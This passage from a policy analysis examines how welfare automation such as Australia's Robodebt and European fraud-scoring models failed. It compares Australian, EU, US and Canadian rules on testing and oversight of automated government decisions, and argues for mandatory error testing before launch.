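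Sweden's employment service found that its model identified more of the people who became long-term unemployed than its caseworkers did. But the model also wrongly flagged so many others that it made about as many mistakes overall as the caseworkers. The service ran this test after introducing the model nationwide, so the caseworkers may already have been using its predictions.

The Swedish test also had a problem that fraud models mostly avoid. If the service flags someone, helps them early and they find a job, the flag looks false even though the help may have worked. Australia's trial could address this by using a lottery to assign people whose scores fall close to the line between two services. If those who got the more intensive service did no better a year later, the line would be in the wrong place, or the service would not be worth its cost.

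The table compares the four main systems on the questions that matter most for a launch.

| System | Compared with staff | Compared with random selection | Errors measured by group | Results public before live use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Yes, but not during the live pilot | None reported | Yes | Partly, through a records request | Dropped in 2023 |
| Rotterdam's risk score | None reported | None reported | Not by the city | No | Out of use since 2021 |
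| UK advances model | None reported | Yes, 2.9 times better | Partly, without false positive rates | No | In use, with retraining promised |
| JSCI | None reported | In a British trial of a similar score | None reported | None reported | Awaiting replacement |

### Which of Robodebt's failures recur

The same mistake appears in both Robodebt and Smart Check. DHS based its Robodebt savings forecast on files that staff had picked out as suspicious, then applied the forecast to everyone else's files. Amsterdam fitted the Smart Check model to people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, then used it on every applicant. In both cases, a random sample of ordinary files would have shown how the selected cases differed from the rest.

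Poor records and secrecy are also recurring problems. Services Australia could not list the debts it had calculated by averaging income, and the DWP cannot tell whether its model treats women or ethnic minorities unfairly. Outsiders had to use freedom of information laws to learn how the Rotterdam and British models treated different groups.

Robodebt's worst feature was the use of its output as proof that someone owed money. None of these four agencies used a score that way. In Amsterdam and Britain, an official had to examine the case first, which is largely why wrongly flagging someone did less damage than Robodebt's false debts.

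Learned models also bring new problems. When Amsterdam corrected its model for one group, errors got worse for another, and the correction that worked on old applications failed on new ones. An agency that corrects a model therefore has to rerun old cases and also test the model on new cases from each group.

The choice of model can also decide who gets flagged. *Impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* fitted several models to German employment records to predict long-term unemployment. The models performed competitively but varied considerably in whom they flagged as high risk. A person might therefore be investigated under one model but not under another that is just as accurate, for reasons unrelated to anything they did. Before launch, an agency could fit several equally good models and count the people on whom they disagree. If there are many, a flag from any one model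 is a weak reason to investigate someone.

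## What current rules require, and whether they would cover Robodebt

If Services Australia decided in December 2026 to restart income averaging with the same software, averaging would still be unlawful, and the new requirements for Cabinet proposals might expose that. But no law would require the agency to find out how many of the debts were false before sending them. The independent MP Kate Chaney points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that Australia has no compulsory framework for automated decisions across government.

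Several newer rules apply only to AI, so they wouldn't cover Robodebt's income averaging, which didn't use AI. This gap extends well beyond Robodebt because relatively simple rule-based systems make most of the federal government's automated decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

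The royal commission made two recommendations about automation in general. Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Under Recommendation 17.2, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its technical workings, fairness and ease of use.

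Both would cover income averaging, but neither requires a test before launch. Publishing Robodebt's business rules might have been enough to expose the flaw. Carney recounts that DHS kept the details so secret that even the lawyers who brought the two Federal Court challenges did not fully know how the scheme worked. A learned model would also need an auditor with access to real cases, and the body proposed in Recommendation 17.2 could do that job.

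The government has implemented neither recommendation. It agreed to consider both, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting in November 2024. The department had found 46 federal Acts that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. It asked what safeguards should apply before a system launches, while it operates and to individual decisions. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting who would monitor and enforce the safeguards, and writes that the work reputedly stalled in committees that disagreed about this.

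In July 2026 the government promised an Attorney-General-led framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The government gave few details. In September, more than three years after the royal commission's report, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

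The framework will need a rule on how much agencies can keep secret. The Attorney-General's Department suggested exemptions for national security, trade secrets and commercially valuable information. Carney thinks welfare systems should have no such exemptions, and that if no supplier will sell software on those terms, the government should build its own. He is right about anything that determines what a person is paid or owes. An agency that can't show a recipient how it calculated a debt probably shouldn't be collecting it.

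Parliament is still considering automation one Act at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects new provisions on automated decisions to include transparency measures and safeguards, but this guidance does not change older Acts. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automating NDIS decisions would make them harder to review, iTnews reported.

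### The AI policy of December 2025

Australia's main compulsory rules for AI in government are in a policy that took effect on 15 December 2025. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the policy binds most federal departments and agencies, but not defence and intelligence bodies. For each use of AI, agencies must name an accountable official, list the use in an internal register and assess its likely impact.

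Robodebt would easily have met the policy's thresholds for harm and influence on decisions. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the policy covers any use of AI that could do more than insignificant harm or that will materially influence administrative decisions. But the policy uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system infers from its input how to generate an output. Robodebt's software divided, compared and subtracted as officials had instructed. Chaney reads the policy as excluding Robodebt and the aged care tool, which is the natural reading, although the meaning of "infers" is open to argument.

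If the policy did apply, DHS would have had to start at the design stage, when agencies must check whether a new use of AI is in scope. Agencies must also identify the legislation that applies, and the guidance includes a question about how they will test later changes to the system. These are good questions, but in 2015 the officials answering them would have been the ones who had just told Cabinet that no legislation was needed.

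The policy's effects are also still hard to judge. The first of its new requirements began on 15 June 2026, and the rest take effect in December 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). In a January statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, DSS listed its process for assessing uses of AI as "in development", with a target of 1 December. Agencies must also publish a general statement about how they use AI. Chaney cites research by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society suggesting that some agencies don't comply with the policy, and she found it unclear whether anyone checks.

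### Services Australia's commitments

Services Australia's transparency statement of February 2025 is broader, covering automation as well as AI, so it would apply to averaging. Carney quotes the agency as committing to test systems offline in controlled environments, and to use them elsewhere only once it has controls against harm. It also promises to keep monitoring them, "immediately pausing any systems if they stop meeting assurance and governance requirements".

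This resembles the silent pilot and the stop rule described earlier, but it has no numbers. DHS could have satisfied it in 2015 by running the software offline and confirming that it divided correctly. The agency sets the requirements that determine whether it must pause a system, and it can rewrite the statement at any time.

Services Australia has also promised to design systems with the people who use them. Carney doubts it would keep that promise when a large saving is at stake, because governments don't publicise such savings before the budget. He suggests requiring the first rollout to be a trial that the agency can change in response to feedback. That would be an improvement only if the agency held back the debts the software calculated during the trial, as in the silent pilot.

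### The privacy duty that begins on 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must include details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Johnson and Harradine explain. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or play a direct and substantial part in making, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, so it would cover Robodebt's income averaging.

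The law requires a privacy policy to describe the kinds of personal information used in automated decisions and the kinds of decisions made. DHS could have complied by writing that it used tax records to identify overpayments, which would not have revealed what was wrong with averaging. The government has agreed to a further reform, but has not yet enacted it, that would let people ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision was made. A recipient who used that right might have learned that DHS had spread their yearly income over 26 fortnights.

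In June 2026, two committees of the Law Society of New South Wales argued that the guidance on the new duty should also consider whether notices reach and inform the people affected, according to LSJ (2026).

Agencies have a poor record of disclosure. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, iTnews reported. None published guidelines or policies on how they used it. The other 19 agencies may not all automate decisions, but the public can't tell which ones do.

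### Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 to implement both recommendations. According to her website, the bill would require agencies to tell people when automation has determined an outcome, let officials override computer decisions, and have the Commonwealth Ombudsman oversee a public register of automated systems. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own framework.

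The policy paper behind the bill covers any decision that an automated process makes or materially influences, whether or not the process is AI, so averaging would clearly count. Chaney proposes a risk assessment before launch, stronger safeguards for high-risk uses and an independent body to enforce the rules. Agencies would publish how each system works, including the results of tests before launch.

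That last item is the most relevant to Robodebt, but it was among the less popular. Nearly 65 per cent of the 761 people who answered Chaney's survey wanted details of each system published, compared with nearly 85 per cent who wanted to be told when a decision about them was automated. The respondents came from one electorate and chose to take part, so the figures are weak evidence of what Australians in general think. The paper also doesn't specify what the test must measure or what result should stop a launch, so an agency could satisfy the proposal by publishing the results of a weak test.

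Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues for a single law by pointing to aged care, where the government now lets people correct the assessment tool's results. The change applies only to "clearly incorrect" results in aged care.

### What the rules demanded of jobseeker penalties

The return of jobseeker penalties in October 2026 tested Australia's rules. The software involved applies written rules, so the AI policy's definition would not ordinarily cover it. DEWR is responsible for the software, so Services Australia's promises were not enough either. DEWR said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). None of the general rules above required DEWR to publish a measured error rate before penalties resumed, even though the same software had already cancelled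 hundreds of people's payments unlawfully.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding test of any of these rules, but it probably would not have applied to Robodebt. The Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and DHS was reclaiming benefits. But the Act defines AI partly by its capacity to infer, and according to its introductory notes, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

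A learned model used for the same purpose would face strict requirements. Its developer must test it before release against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, much like the pilot recommended earlier. The developer must also keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A public agency must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears to endanger those rights. For benefit systems, however, developers generally certify their own compliance, and regulators can inspect and intervene later.

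These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The Act as first passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

An older EU law would have covered part of Robodebt. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a default ban on solely automated decisions. The ban applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, whatever the technology, but a country can authorise them by law if it adds safeguards. The debts that the OCI raised against people who never replied would fall under this ban. After 2017, DHS could have argued that these decisions were no longer solely automated because its officers made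 two phone calls. A court might have rejected that argument, but an agency could try to avoid the rule this way, by adding a person who has no effect on the decision.

The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough. DHS's debt notices did not explain the calculation. But people can use the right to an explanation only after the agency has made a decision about them. Before launch, the GDPR can require the agency to assess the risks to people's rights, but it sets no limit on wrong decisions.

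### The United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the following in place for such systems:

- testing before launch that reflects how the system will perform in real use, and a plan for reducing the risks;
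- an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system;
- continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight;
- a way for people to appeal.

If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's own chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is a real power to stop a system, but that officer may be under the same pressure to deliver savings as the officials who ask for the waiver.

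The memorandum would not cover averaging, because its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour is defined only by human-written rules. It also would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS fraud software, because a state agency ran it. States run many of America's benefit programmes, including unemployment insurance and SNAP.

### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would have covered Robodebt. It has been in force since 2019 and applies to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, including rule-based systems. Before launch, a department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, depending partly on how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed.

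Under the directive, DHS would have faced several of the questions it avoided. A department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage. It must check that its data are relevant and accurate, a standard that yearly totals did not meet as evidence of fortnightly income. It must also test for anything that might unfairly affect the results. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule, including whether they comply with the legislation. Such a compliance check might also have caught Australia's unlawful jobseeker cancellations, if someone had consulted the amended Act.

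From the second level up, the department must have experts review the system and must publish at least a summary of their findings. At the third level, a person must make the final decision. Robodebt arguably belonged at the third level, because a large debt can do lasting damage, but DHS would have completed its own questionnaire. An optimistic official could have chosen the second level, reasoning that recipients could appeal and get their money back.

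Even under Canada's rules, DHS might therefore have launched averaging with a completed questionnaire and a favourable in-house legal opinion, without measuring the rate of false debts. Launching would have been harder, though, because outsiders could have read the assessment and the expert review.

The table compares the rules, including those that are only proposals.

| Rules | Cover averaging? | Test before launch | Monitoring | Power to stop | Outside audit |
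|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 (not implemented) | Yes | None | By an audit body | Not specified | Yes |
| Australian AI policy | Almost certainly not | Impact assessment by the agency | Yes, method left open | No error limit | None required |
| Services Australia's commitments | Yes | Offline trial, no pass mark | Yes | Pause if the system fails the agency's own requirements | None promised |
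| Australian privacy duty | Yes | None | None | None | Of the disclosure only |
| Chaney's proposals (not law) | Yes | Risk assessment, with test results published | Yes | Officials can override high-risk decisions | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Yes | Agency must suspend a dangerous system, and regulators can intervene | Regulators can inspect |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Tests reflecting real use | Yes | Agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply, unless it grants a waiver | None required |
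| Canadian directive | Yes | Impact assessment and checks of data and bias | Yes, on a schedule | No error limit | Expert review from the second level |

The two sets of rules with the most demanding tests, the EU's and America's, are also the ones that leave out systems like Robodebt.

### Should duties follow the technology or its effect?

There are reasonable arguments for writing separate rules for AI. Learned models need some tests, such as those for drift, that would be pointless for a written rule. A broad definition of automated decisions also covers a lot of harmless software. Chaney's examples of such decisions include calculating a Medicare rebate after a doctor's visit. The Attorney-General's Department warned that if the framework covered every administrative action, agencies might face extra costs with no clear benefit to individuals.

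A false debt does the same harm whether a person wrote the formula or a machine learned it from data. Robodebt, income apportionment and the unlawful jobseeker cancellations all involved written rules, so a law limited to AI would have missed Australia's worst recent failures in automated welfare. A definition based on technology also gives agencies a reason to describe their software as something other than AI. The boundary between AI and written rules can be hard to find, too. Suppose an agency fits a risk score to past cases, rounds the results to whole points and prints them on a form for staff to add up. The form is now a simple written rule, although its numbers came from data and may reproduce the same bias as the original score.

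The sensible compromise is to require testing based on a system's effect on people and to choose the tests based on its technology. Every system that can cut, stop or reclaim a benefit would need a legal check, a comparison with ground truth and a limit on errors. A learned model would also need tests for drift and for errors in each group. Canada's directive comes fairly close to this.

### Carney's case against risk-based rules

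Rules that select systems by their effect must also set how strict to be with each one. Canada, the EU and Chaney's paper all take the usual approach of putting the strictest duties on the riskiest uses. Carney argues that this works badly in welfare, and his main example is income apportionment, the method of spreading a payslip over two benefit fortnights. Each error was usually small, so an official might have rated the calculation as low-risk. Yet it produced at least 100,000 wrong payments, and small errors built up over many years. For instance, an error of $5 a fortnight affecting 100,000 people would add up to $13 million a year.

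He also objects that risk ratings require officials to decide how much money matters to people much poorer than themselves. He cites research going back to the 1960s to argue that an accusation of wrongdoing, or any debt at all, may hurt people on the economic margins more than it hurts others. He would instead base regulation on the kinds of harm a system can do. One list he favours includes the time and money people spend dealing with a system and their loss of control. Robodebt's recipients experienced both while searching for old payslips.

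A defender of risk ratings could reply that apportionment shows only that officials should multiply the size of an error by the number of people and years affected. Regulators can't examine everything equally closely, and auditing an automatic change of address as thoroughly as a debt would waste effort.

That reply works only if the agency already knows how often its system is wrong. Staff had apportioned income for years without realising there was a problem, so they would have put the chance of error close to zero. DHS told Cabinet that Robodebt involved no change to how it assessed income, and could have rated it low-risk on that basis. A risk rating made before testing depends on a guess about the error rate, which the test is supposed to measure.

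The harm a wrong decision would do is much easier to foresee than how often wrong decisions will happen. Anyone could have predicted in 2015 that a false demand for $5,000 would hurt an unemployed person. A framework could therefore require a basic test, such as checking 300 random cases against pay records, for every system that can take money from someone on benefits. The agency would rate the system's risk only after seeing the results, then use the rating to decide how large and frequent later audits should be.
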